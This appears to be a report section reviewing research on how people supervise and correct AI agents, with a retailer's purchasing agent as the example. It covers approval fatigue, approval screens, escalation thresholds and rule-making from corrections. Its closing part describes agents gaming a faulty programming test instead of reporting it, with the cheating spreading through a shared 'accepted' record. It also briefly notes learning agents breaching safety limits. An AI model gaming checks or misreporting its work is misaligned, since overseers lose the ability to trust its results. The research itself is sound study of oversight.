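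Sometimes the agent should learn from the action it proposed rather than the one that was executed. If a supplier regularly ships half of what the agent orders, the agent should learn that ordering 900 units brings 450. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can choose between these effects by how they record an intervention. Q-learning ignores the change if the log contains only the executed action, but treats it as part of how the world responds if the log contains the proposed action. The retailer would want to record the executed action when a planner cuts an order and the proposed action when a supplier ships too little, so its log must distinguish between the two cases.

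If a reason takes 15 seconds to type, explaining 100 flagged orders a day takes 25 minutes. Planners in a hurry may also enter the same vague reason every time. The record cannot show what the larger order would have earned, though it can help the retailer estimate it. For example, if 100 units sold out after six days, the retailer would have sold about 117 in the full week if demand had stayed steady. That estimate will be too low if most customers shop on the seventh day. The field studies cover real override records, which show how often managers' reasons prove correct.

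### Running the agent in parallel

A firm can also let the agent make decisions without carrying them out, while people or an older system continue to do the work. The agent then cannot do any damage, and the firm can compare the two sets of decisions.

Parallel running works well for forecasts, such as the pharmaceutical company's revenue projections. For orders, it tests an agent that orders less than its planners much better than one that orders more. If the planner orders 120 units when the agent would have ordered 100, and five are left over, the retailer knows demand was 115 and can calculate that the agent's order would have earned $500. If the planner orders 100 when the agent would have ordered 120, and the product sells out, the retailer can't tell how many of the other 20 units would have sold.

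The retailer also pays for the agent while saving no work, since planners still place every order. A simulator can fill in some missing results. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal by Riedl and Harrison to let an interrupted agent finish its task in simulation. But to simulate customer demand, the retailer would have to estimate it from the same censored sales records.

### Small trials with a loss limit

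Someone has to order 120 units to find out whether 120 would sell. The retailer could let the agent's order through at two of its 40 warehouses. At worst, none of the extra 20 units at each warehouse sell, and the retailer loses $40 a week per warehouse, or $80 a week in total. With a loss limit of $400, the trial can run for at least five weeks.

Five weeks may not be enough. If demand is equally likely to be 115 or 80, the larger order gains $65 in half the weeks and loses $40 in the other half. To distinguish the average gain of $12.50 from chance with the usual 95% confidence, the retailer needs about 70 results, or 35 weeks of results from two warehouses. Five cold weeks in a row would exhaust the loss limit and end a trial that was likely to pay off. Ten warehouses would produce enough results in seven weeks, but if they are in the same region they share the same weather, so their results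 provide less information than results from independent warehouses would.

The purchasing software should enforce the limit, because the agent may not stay within it. In another of the worlds that Leike and colleagues built, a robot had to cross an island without touching the water and was always given its distance from the water. Both learning systems learned to cross, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither had a way to use the distance as a limit.

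Trials are also suitable only for actions that the firm can undo or whose losses it can afford. A retailer can sell leftover ice cream at a discount, but it cannot take back a dismissal or a leaked customer file.

### Random exemption from override

A trial at chosen warehouses shows only what happens at those warehouses. To learn about the orders that planners dispute, the retailer can let a random share of them through unchanged. The planner enters a decision as usual, and the software then chooses at random whether to apply it. The random choice comes after the decision because planners who knew which orders were exempt might review them differently.

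The probability of exemption can differ between orders, as long as the software records it. Suppose planners dispute 100 small orders and 100 large ones in a quarter. The retailer exempts half of the small orders but, to limit its losses, only a tenth of the large ones. Compared with what the planner's version would have earned, the agent's version earns $10 more per order on the 50 exempt small orders and $30 less per order on the ten exempt large ones.

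A simple average over the 60 exempt orders misleadingly favours the agent, by $3.33 per order, because it includes too few large orders, which the retailer exempted less often. To correct for this, the retailer can weight each result by the inverse of its probability of exemption, so that each small order counts twice and each large one ten times. The weighted average is (50 × 2 × $10 − 10 × 10 × $30)/200 = −$10 per order, so the planners were right on average across all 200 disputes.

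To learn this, the retailer has to let through orders that a competent person believes are wrong. The ten large orders cost it $300. The estimate is also unstable, because one exempt large order that lost an extra $1,000 would lower the weighted average by $50. If the retailer exempts no orders that might do serious harm, it learns nothing about them. A firm also has to decide in advance who is responsible for an exempt order that fails, since the planner tried to stop it.

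Orseau and Armstrong's θ similarly keeps the agent exploring despite interruptions. In their theory, the exemptions gradually disappear, but a retailer whose market keeps changing should retain a few, because this summer's disputed orders may differ from last summer's.

### Changing rules instead of single decisions

Herrmann's advice to change the rules when planners keep making the same cut also suits an agent that learns. Under the new rule, the agent can propose a suitable order itself, which leaves no override for it to misread or avoid. The agent should adapt to the new rule, so the firm does not need it to ignore the change. *TellOnce* (2026) describes software that turns a user's corrections into reusable rules without changing the model. This report covers that approach with other tests of agents that learn from correction.

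A wrong rule does more damage than a wrong override. If the manager's habit of cutting to 100 becomes a cap for all 40 warehouses, it costs $2,600 in a week when each could have sold 115. With every warehouse capped, sales data would not show demand above 100 anywhere, so the retailer could not use them to discover that the cap is too low. Rules take longer to write and test than a single cut, and the retailer must recheck the agent's reliability after each change. The retailer could reduce these drawbacks by giving each new rule an end date and exempting a few randomly chosen warehouses.

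### When people and machines learn from each other

So far, this section has covered how an agent learns when a person intervenes. In a firm, planners also learn from the agent, and several models describe what happens when both learn at once.

Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues (2021) simulated organisations in which people and machine-learning systems add to a shared stock of knowledge. They varied how well the systems could learn at the start, how much people readjusted them, and whether people mainly explored new ideas or used what they already knew. *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) summarises the results.

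A system that learned well from the start reduced the need for people to explore. Readjusting the system mostly helped, but the benefit depended on the other two factors:

| System at the start | People mostly use existing knowledge | People mostly explore |
|---|---|---|
| Learns poorly | Readjustment helps, but each further increase adds less | Readjustment helps, and each further increase adds more |
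| Learns well | Each further increase in readjustment adds less | Readjustment helps up to a point, after which more does harm |

Constant readjustment can therefore make an organisation worse at learning when its people explore and the system already learns well. The study still concludes that firms need at least moderate readjustment and should never take people out of the process completely. It adds that the work needs people who understand the problem, so firms should not leave it to the IT department. In fast-changing conditions, firms also needed people who explored and a quick way to get their knowledge into the system. These findings suggest that the retailer should let planners improve the agent's rules but limit how often they do it. The retailer cannot use the simulations to set that limit, because they do not represent any particular firm.

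Sturm's dissertation also studies a real trading firm where people and a learning system advised each other. The traders used a wider range of trading algorithms than the system did, and the system retrained on their choices. In simple situations, the system recommended one particular algorithm, but the traders used others in 65% of these trades. After retraining on the results of those alternatives, the system still rated its original choice higher and recommended it more widely. In other situations, it changed its advice. The traders and the system did better together than either did alone.

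Unlike those of the manager who always cuts to 100, the traders' overrides went in many directions and produced results that the system could compare. But this evidence comes from one firm, and the results of trading decisions are unusually easy to measure.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) reaches a less optimistic result. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that giving a population an easy way to copy others may leave it no better adapted than before. Copying saves effort, but copiers discover nothing new. As their number grows, more people copy outdated behaviour, until copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves.

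Collins and colleagues added an AI system that learns from the whole population. In their simulation, 1,000 people try to find the best behaviour in a world that has a 1% chance of changing at each step. A person who learns alone succeeds about 63% of the time, after subtracting a penalty that doesn't apply to asking the AI. In the long run, about 58% of the population was well adapted, the same as without the AI. Blocking access to the AI whenever people would do better alone reduced reliance on it but did not raise that share.

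It did help for people to look at the AI's answer and, if it was wrong, work out the answer themselves. Suppose the AI is right 58% of the time and a person working alone is right 63% of the time. If people always recognise a wrong answer, the combination is right in 58% of cases plus 63% of the remaining 42%, or about 84% in total. If they notice only 14% of wrong answers, the combination is right 62% of the time, slightly less than a person working alone.

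The simulation also covered loss of skill. Each time people learned from the AI, their chance of learning successfully alone fell by a tenth, so after seven times it was less than half its original value. The population ended up worse adapted than it would have been without this loss. It did better when people could also learn from each other, even though that carried a higher penalty, because over time they turned away from the AI, which was weakening their skills. Planners who copy the agent while the agent trains on their approved orders are in much the same position, so somebody has to keep checking what customers want.

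Protecting people from mistakes can prevent them from learning. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that chooses which medical tests a doctor sees. The doctor understands one test perfectly, slightly overrates another and greatly overrates the third, which is the most informative. For a single patient, hiding the third test works best, giving the doctor an average error of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 when the doctor sees all three.

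But a doctor who never sees that test can't learn to read it. If the doctor learns a test's true importance after one use, hiding the third test leaves an error of 0.09 for every later patient, while showing all three reduces the error to zero. Over three patients, the total error is 0.2725 with the test hidden and 0.2525 with it shown. The model assumes that the algorithm knows both the truth and the doctor's misunderstandings, but no purchasing agent knows both. A slower learner would need more patients before the benefit of seeing all three tests outweighed the early mistakes, so a firm that judges its planners on this week's results would have little reason to allow those mistakes.

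## Experiments on people as supervisors

Most of the models above depend on the share of wrong decisions that a person notices. Experimenters can measure this share by planting the mistakes themselves, because they then know how many there were to find.

Older experiments mostly paired a person with an AI system on a single decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in a meta-analysis and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If a planner alone gets 70% of orders right and the software gets 90%, a team that gets 85% right does worse by this measure, even though the planner has improved. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites the meta-analysis as a warning about badly designed supervision. An average can hide successes, such as the ordering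 game of Baek and colleagues, in which people improved on the model's recommendations. Newer experiments use agents that work through many steps, so they can also show when and why people miss a mistake.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment on approval gates. Claude Code is the company's agent for writing software, and it can ask the user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

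Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked far more of the same commands.

The fall is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, most of them harmless. If the retailer's planners tired in the same way, a four-minute check would pay for itself only at error rates above 20%, up from 5.9%.

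Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the result to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with the automated check. The task was also artificial because testers had none of their own work at risk. A developer whose own database was in danger might read more carefully. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, or whether it chose at random when the dangerous one appeared. People who click through prompts quickly may reach 50 sooner, so part of the fall may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

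Records of real code reviews show a similar pattern. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who reviewed code written by agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper argues that this drop in comments is too large to be explained only by reviewers learning that the agents were reliable. It also argues that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more code but still inspect it as closely.

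### What the approver sees

A better approval screen might help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

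| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The organised screen quoted the user's instruction and showed, in one place, what the agent was about to send and the sources it had used to build the file. For the ice cream order, such a screen might show that the figure of 900 cases is based on sales from last week, when there was a heatwave.

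Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it is uncertain whether organising that information helped further. After adjustment, people approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the organised screen than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

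Better screens also take more time and lead people to block some good work. If ten of the retailer's 100 flagged orders are bad and planners perform like these volunteers, moving from the short description to the organised screen would catch about three more bad orders a day. It would also block about five more good ones and take 28 more minutes.

Even with the most basic screen, the volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, although the danger was often harder to see. They may have been more alert because there were only 12 requests and, on average, half were unsafe. A purchasing department is more like Anthropic's test, with long runs of harmless requests. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether the benefit of their screen lasts through 50 prompts, so the screen is not yet proven to counter fatigue.

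A clearer display can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 people. In the first, participants supervised the agent through a detailed list of its steps. Ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. One participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket held two.

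The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the display than without it that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process was reasonable. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but a firm that tested such a display only by asking its planners how confident they felt would reach the wrong conclusion.

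People are much better at catching an agent's mistakes when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that failed a check, and sometimes faulty code that passed every check (a silent failure). Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not expose the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. The unflagged order an agent placed for 260 cases of ice cream was also a silent failure.

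### Reviewing the plan or the steps

Firms can also change when people intervene. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared reviewing an agent's plan with reviewing its steps. The researchers divided 248 people into four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action as it came up, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The agent carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

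| Task | Neither | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (faulty plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip (correct plan, but the agent often picks the wrong itinerary) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The differences in the average are too small to distinguish from chance. In individual tasks, reviewing helped when the agent had made a mistake at the stage people were reviewing. Editing the plan corrected a few currency exchanges, and reviewing steps caught some of the wrong itineraries. But people also made some correct plans worse by editing them. They were poor at telling which plans needed editing. In the two groups that could not change the currency plan, it failed every time, yet only 11% and 20% of people distrusted it.

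The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. Current agents make fewer mistakes in such simple tasks, so a reviewer has fewer mistakes to fix and more chances to make a correct plan worse.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites in four ways. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision was built around a plan. People's ability to stop such actions once they were visible did not improve as much, so they still need a way to step in after reviewing the plan.

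Plan review can also take a lot of time. *Waypoint* (2026) tested an interface in which programmers and a coding agent work on the plan together. Reviewing and revising plans took 18.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 minutes in the agent's ordinary planning mode, and the programmers still reviewed only parts of the plan.

On long tasks, a few checks along the way can save time compared with one check at the end. Suppose an agent takes eight steps of 20 seconds each and makes a mistake at step 2. If a person finds it only at the end, the agent must redo seven steps, for a total of 300 seconds. If the person checks after step 4, the agent redoes only three steps, and the total is 220 seconds plus the time for the extra check. If the mistake comes at step 8, the earlier check saves no time.

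Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, used this reasoning to schedule checks and tested the schedule with 48 people. Checks during the task cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check was also 38% quicker, because people had fewer steps to review. The agent was simulated, and six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to stay alert. The experiment supports early checks as a way to save work, but it is weak evidence on whether people would keep paying attention to an agent that is nearly always right.

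### Keeping control over prices

A supervisor may also have to decide whether to hand over control at all. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice with 300 participants playing competing firms. In each market, two sellers repeatedly chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers would pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper seller, or split equally between the two if prices matched. Each participant played five games of many rounds, with the sellers shuffled between games.

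One group of 100 set prices without help. Another could hand all pricing to an algorithm for a whole game. The third could receive the algorithm's recommendations and override them in any round. The algorithm had learned to collude in earlier simulations. It charged 4, the most profitable price for the two sellers together, as long as its rival did the same. If the rival undercut it, it cut its price to 1 until both sellers had charged 1, and then returned to 4.

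On average, 82% of participants chose to use the algorithm when they could override its recommendations, compared with 53% when using it meant full delegation. Both shares fell as people gained experience. The difference fits earlier research on algorithm aversion, which found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output.

Giving sellers the option to use the algorithm eventually lowered prices. In the first game, the average market price was 2.52 without the algorithm, 0.64 higher with full delegation and 0.43 lower with recommendations. By the fifth game, sellers without the algorithm had learned to keep prices higher, at an average of 3.12. In that game, the average was 0.40 lower with full delegation and 0.90 lower with recommendations.

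Overrides explain much of the fall in the recommendation group. When the algorithm recommended 1, participants charged more in 32% to 43% of cases, often because the low price seemed like a bad idea to them. But the algorithm returned to 4 only after both sellers had charged 1, so each override prolonged the period of low prices. Each seller earned 120 points per round when both fully delegated, but about 69 when both received recommendations they could override.

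Under full delegation, many sellers who kept control of their prices exploited rivals who had handed theirs to the algorithm. They charged 3 when the algorithm charged 4, which won them the whole market, then charged 1 to reset the algorithm and repeated the cycle. Each two-round cycle earned them 210 points (180 + 30), less than the 240 they would have earned by charging 4 both times. But their rivals earned only 30, and the researchers think these sellers cared more about beating their rivals than about their own profits.

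Customers were better off when the collusion broke down, so the overrides were mistakes only from the sellers' point of view. The result suggests that supervisors who change single steps of a long strategy can do worse than if they had either followed it or dropped it. A manager who overrides a pricing agent needs to know how the agent will respond. The experiment cannot show how overrides affect an agent's learning, because the algorithm did not change during play.

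### Stepping in too early

An AI supervisor does not get tired, but it may intervene too soon. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models as teachers of a small language model that solved problems step by step. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time, and could wait or interrupt once with a message.

On 30 brain teasers, the human teachers interrupted in 74% of cases, on average about three-quarters of the way through the student's reasoning. The four language models interrupted in 94% of cases, on average about a quarter of the way through. When the student would have reached the right answer alone, people interrupted 37% of the time and the models 72%. The models also gave away the full solution in 14.2% of their messages, compared with 5.4% for people. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made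 little difference.

A larger test added mathematics and code and used no human teachers. In this test, the interruptions raised the student's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the problem it was working on, but they did not reliably help it solve a related problem afterwards, even though it could look back at the whole exchange.

When the models saw the student's complete reasoning and knew whether the final answer was right, they interrupted in 54% of cases instead of 90%, and in less than 3% of the cases in which the student was right. This suggests that a firm should let an AI supervisor see a finished proposal before deciding whether to step in, as Seck's design does. But a supervisor of purchasing will not know whether an order is right, so the firm should not expect the same improvement.

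The experiment is weak evidence about business agents for other reasons too. Only 50 people took part, 25 of them under the conditions compared here, and newer models have replaced the four that Teo and colleagues tested. The teachers lost nothing by interrupting and were there to help a student, which may have encouraged them to step in. The student's mistakes did no damage, so waiting was safer than it would be when an agent is placing an order that the supplier won't cancel.

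## Tests of how agents escalate, recover and learn from correction

Supervision by exception depends on the agent as well as the planner. The agent must escalate often enough for people to see its mistakes, but not so often that it saves no work. Researchers have tested how agents decide when to escalate, whether they repair their own errors, and what they do differently after a correction.

### When agents hand over a case

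DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight language models decisions with known answers, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. The prompt included a clue of known accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied the clue and measured how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results and defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

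The thresholds varied widely, even between models from the same developer. GPT-5-mini's was 53%, so it usually acted even when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, while the smaller GPT-5-nano's was 91%. In the Qwen3.5 family, the larger model was more cautious, with a threshold of 81% compared with 56% for the smaller one. For two other models, the line never fell to half, even at perfect accuracy. The thresholds are rough summaries, because some models' escalation rates rose and fell irregularly.

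If the retailer switched its agent from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini, far fewer orders would reach the planners, even though nobody had decided to give the agent more authority. Newer models have since replaced both, but a firm would still need to measure the escalation threshold again each time it changed models.

The right threshold depends on the costs of mistakes and escalations, as in the review rule. If a mistake costs four times as much as an escalation, a model should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often two models made the right choice by this standard.

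| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The clue alone | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The clue and the cost of a mistake | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| The clue and more time to reason | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| All three | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the cost made little difference unless it could also reason at length. When it reasoned at length without being told the cost, its predictions were more accurate, but it escalated less, so its choices were no better overall.

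Fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights) worked best. The researchers trained Qwen on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the clue and calculate the expected cost of acting. It then chose correctly almost every time, including on film recommendations, which it had not seen in training. But when they removed the clue, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually 75% to 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with the wrong number. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

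So the training taught the model to use a reliable error rate but not to estimate one, and the retailer would still have to supply that rate. The tests also covered only yes-or-no decisions with fixed costs.

### Why agents ask needless questions

An agent can also escalate when it already has everything it needs to act. Zavattari and colleagues built a small test in which an agent sees three items and a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now". If only one draft is for Sam, the agent should act. Four of the five models they studied asked a question in 84% to 90% of such cases, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so in about 36%. The researchers had screened 13 model families and kept only those that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted, so these rates are weak evidence about models in general.

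Four of the five models asked needless questions even though their internal activity showed that they treated the request as clear. Only Phi-4 seemed to ask because it was unsure. To measure this activity, the researchers trained simple classifiers on it just before each answer, one to detect whether the model treated the request as ambiguous and another to detect whether it was about to ask. Shifting the activity that signalled a coming question turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions across the five models. Shifting the activity that represented ambiguity had almost no effect in the two models where the researchers tried it.

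The researchers trained the classifier for questions on an intervention log that marked each point where a supervisor would have had to step in. They then used both classifiers to adjust one model, Qwen2.5-3B, while it ran. The adjustment took effect only when the model treated a request as clear but was about to ask a question. Across three runs of 200 requests each, total failures fell from 86–95 per run to 16–24. Simply telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions made results worse in every run.

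The adjustment also stopped the agent from asking two to four of about 93 necessary questions per run, and the agent guessed instead. The scoring treats a needless question and a wrong guess as equally bad, but for the retailer a question takes a minute, while a wrong guess could send 900 cases to the wrong warehouse.

The supervisor in these tests was a fixed rule with access to the right answer. It took the place of human supervisors, who would be slower and less consistent. Two human annotators mostly agreed with its verdicts on samples, though one was the paper's first author. The models were small and the tasks very simple. A firm that rents its model usually can't adjust the model's internal activity.

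Fine-tuning on the logged corrections is more widely available. It met the researchers' standards in nine of ten runs on the other four models but failed in all three runs on Qwen, because the agent stopped asking 11 to 14 of roughly 100 necessary questions and began repeating questions the user had already answered. A firm that trains on its intervention log should test the cases where the agent was right to ask before training, as well as those where it was wrong to.

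Some failures can be fixed without changing the model. In an earlier version of the test, agents repeated a question after receiving an answer in 45% to 67% of cases. In the two models the researchers rechecked, the repetition stopped once the software showed the agent its previous question. Checking what the agent can see takes much less work than retraining the model.

### Errors that agents repair themselves

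In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 records of agents browsing the web and using office software. In one record, an agent looking up a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. Two AI models helped find such errors, and three researchers checked every label.

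The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors without help. They repaired 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one repair took 78. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9% of its errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Repairing errors was linked to finishing the task only when agents repaired all of them. Agents finished 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Easier tasks may have both fewer lasting errors and more successes, so the repairs may not explain the whole difference.

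Agents may also learn from fixing an error. After fixing one, they fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same task, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. This could be because agents reuse what worked, or because some types of error are easy, since the comparison starts with errors the agents had already fixed.

### The cost of stepping in

If a supervisor intervened in every desktop error, more than half of the interventions would be unnecessary because the agent would have recovered on its own. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that estimates from the agent's last few steps whether it will recover. On average across three models, the predictor flagged about 66% of the errors that the agent did not recover from, and about 71% of its warnings were correct. At those rates, a supervisor facing 100 desktop errors would intervene in about 42. About 12 of those interventions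 would be unnecessary, and about 15 errors that needed help would get none. The researchers did not intervene in any errors, so they could not measure whether doing so would have helped.

In other research, intervening sometimes made results worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares runs of the same tasks with and without intervention. In one test, intervening rescued seven tasks that would have failed and spoiled 11 that would have succeeded.

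If an agent fails in a share *p* of tasks, and stepping in rescues a share *r* of failures but spoils a share *s* of successes, intervention helps only when

*p* · *r* > (1 − *p*) · *s*.

Suppose human intervention rescues 30% of tasks that an agent would have failed and spoils 10% of those it would have completed successfully. If the agent fails half the time, intervening in 1,000 tasks rescues 150 and spoils 50. If it fails only 10% of the time, intervening in 1,000 tasks rescues 30 and spoils 90. Supervision that worked well with last year's agent can therefore do harm after an upgrade, even if the supervisors are just as skilled.

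Needless intervention can also mislead the retailer. If a planner corrects a draft order that the agent was about to fix, the log will record a mistake that would not have reached the final order. The retailer may then tighten the agent's limits, and the agent loses a chance to practise fixing its own mistakes.

Waiting for an agent to correct itself also has risks. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), inserting failed actions and their error messages into agents' histories lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length. More importantly, an error may become impossible to repair during the wait. If the purchasing agent enters 900 cases instead of 200, it can correct the figure without harm before sending the order. If it sends the order first, the supplier may already be loading the lorry. The retailer should therefore let the agent revise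 its drafts freely, but require approval before it sends an order.

### Turning a correction into a rule

After a person corrects an agent, the agent has to apply the correction to later cases where it is relevant. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) tested this in 71 scenarios from financial analysis and customer support. In each, the agent worked on one case and received corrections, then faced a different case to which the same lesson might apply. Without any memory, the agent met 10% of the requirements. It met 55% when the software looked up relevant passages from the old conversations, and 95% when the software turned the corrections into short, explicit rules and showed each one at the step where it applied.

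For example, the retailer should turn the planner's remark about the heatwave into a short rule and show the agent that rule when it opens the sales data, instead of storing the whole conversation.

Adding a one-sentence reason to each rule did not help and slightly lowered compliance in some models. When given a reason, models sometimes treated the rule as inapplicable. The retailer should still record planners' reasons for staff to use, but the most important thing to give the agent is the condition under which the rule applies. The researchers designed both the system and the test, and another AI model did most of the scoring, so independent tests may show smaller gains.

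A rule can also be right for one case and wrong for the next. *After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) tested how an agent performs when given the record of a related task that an agent had failed and then repaired with feedback. On insurance and consulting tasks from one benchmark, the agent succeeded 42% of the time with no record, 23% with a record of the failure alone, and 67% with a record that included the repair. On a second benchmark covering banking, law and consulting, the record with the repair brought no comparable benefit.

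The researchers' examples suggest a reason. On the first benchmark, repairs often taught a procedure that applied to every customer, such as opening a ticket before acting and closing it afterwards. On the second, a repair could contain a choice that suited only the original task. In one case, a user had approved full-year discounting, a way of valuing future income, but the next task explicitly asked for mid-year discounting. The agent calculated both but submitted the full-year version because its notes described that method as approved.

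Tablan and colleagues found that agents can benefit from lessons about their failures, but their agents faced the same requests again. Zhang and Lin's agents faced new requests and did worse with an uncorrected failure in their notes than with nothing in them. The retailer should attach a correction to a stored failure or keep it out of the agent's notes.

A firm with access to a model's weights can also store lessons in small add-ons to the model. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents drew these lessons from their failures. Add-ons trained on one set of tasks raised success on a different set from 75.0% to 87.5%.

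### Agent Gym: from an expert's correction to an approved rule

Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Gym*, describe a way for experts to correct an agent without asking engineers to rewrite it. The authors work at Google Cloud, and their working example processes invoices. Suppose the agent rejects a cleaning company's invoice because it lacks an order number, although that company's contract doesn't require one. The correction would go through these steps:

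1. An accounts clerk opens the case and explains the mistake in ordinary language.
2. A language model drafts a rule, for example: if the supplier is this company and the only problem is a missing order number, continue processing.
3. The software checks the rule's format and whether it matches the invoice in question. If it doesn't, the model broadens the conditions.
4. The software runs the conditions on a sample of other cases. If the rule also catches invoices it shouldn't, the model adds conditions such as the supplier's name or a range of amounts. After three failed attempts, the clerk sees the rule with a warning.
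5. The clerk approves, revises or rejects the rule. The software backs up the existing rules, then saves the new one with the approver's name and the date.

From then on, the rule corrects the agent's output before it takes effect. Ordinary code checks whether a rule matches, so the same case always gets the same result. Depending on the rule, the software then changes one field itself, has a language model fill in certain fields, or has the model resume work that the agent ended too early. The agent's original answer stays in the record next to the corrected one, which avoids crediting the agent with a person's decision.

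The agent doesn't learn from this correction, so it will reject the cleaning company's next invoice too, and the rule will correct it again. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues suggest that engineers should eventually build frequent corrections into the agent and retire the rules, but the software doesn't yet do this. It also doesn't track whether each rule improves results, so an outdated rule could keep changing invoices for years.

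The checks show which sampled cases a rule would affect. They don't guarantee that the rule is correct, although the paper says they do, because the clerk may be wrong about the contract and the sample may miss an unusual invoice. The paper reports a working system with a suite of software tests, but gives no figures on whether invoices became more accurate or experts spent less time on corrections.

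### What accepted work teaches other agents

Agents can also learn from approvals that nobody intended as lessons. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. One test for each problem contained an error, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could still cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

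When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of each other's code, which the software labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models' weights never changed, so the difference came only from the record.

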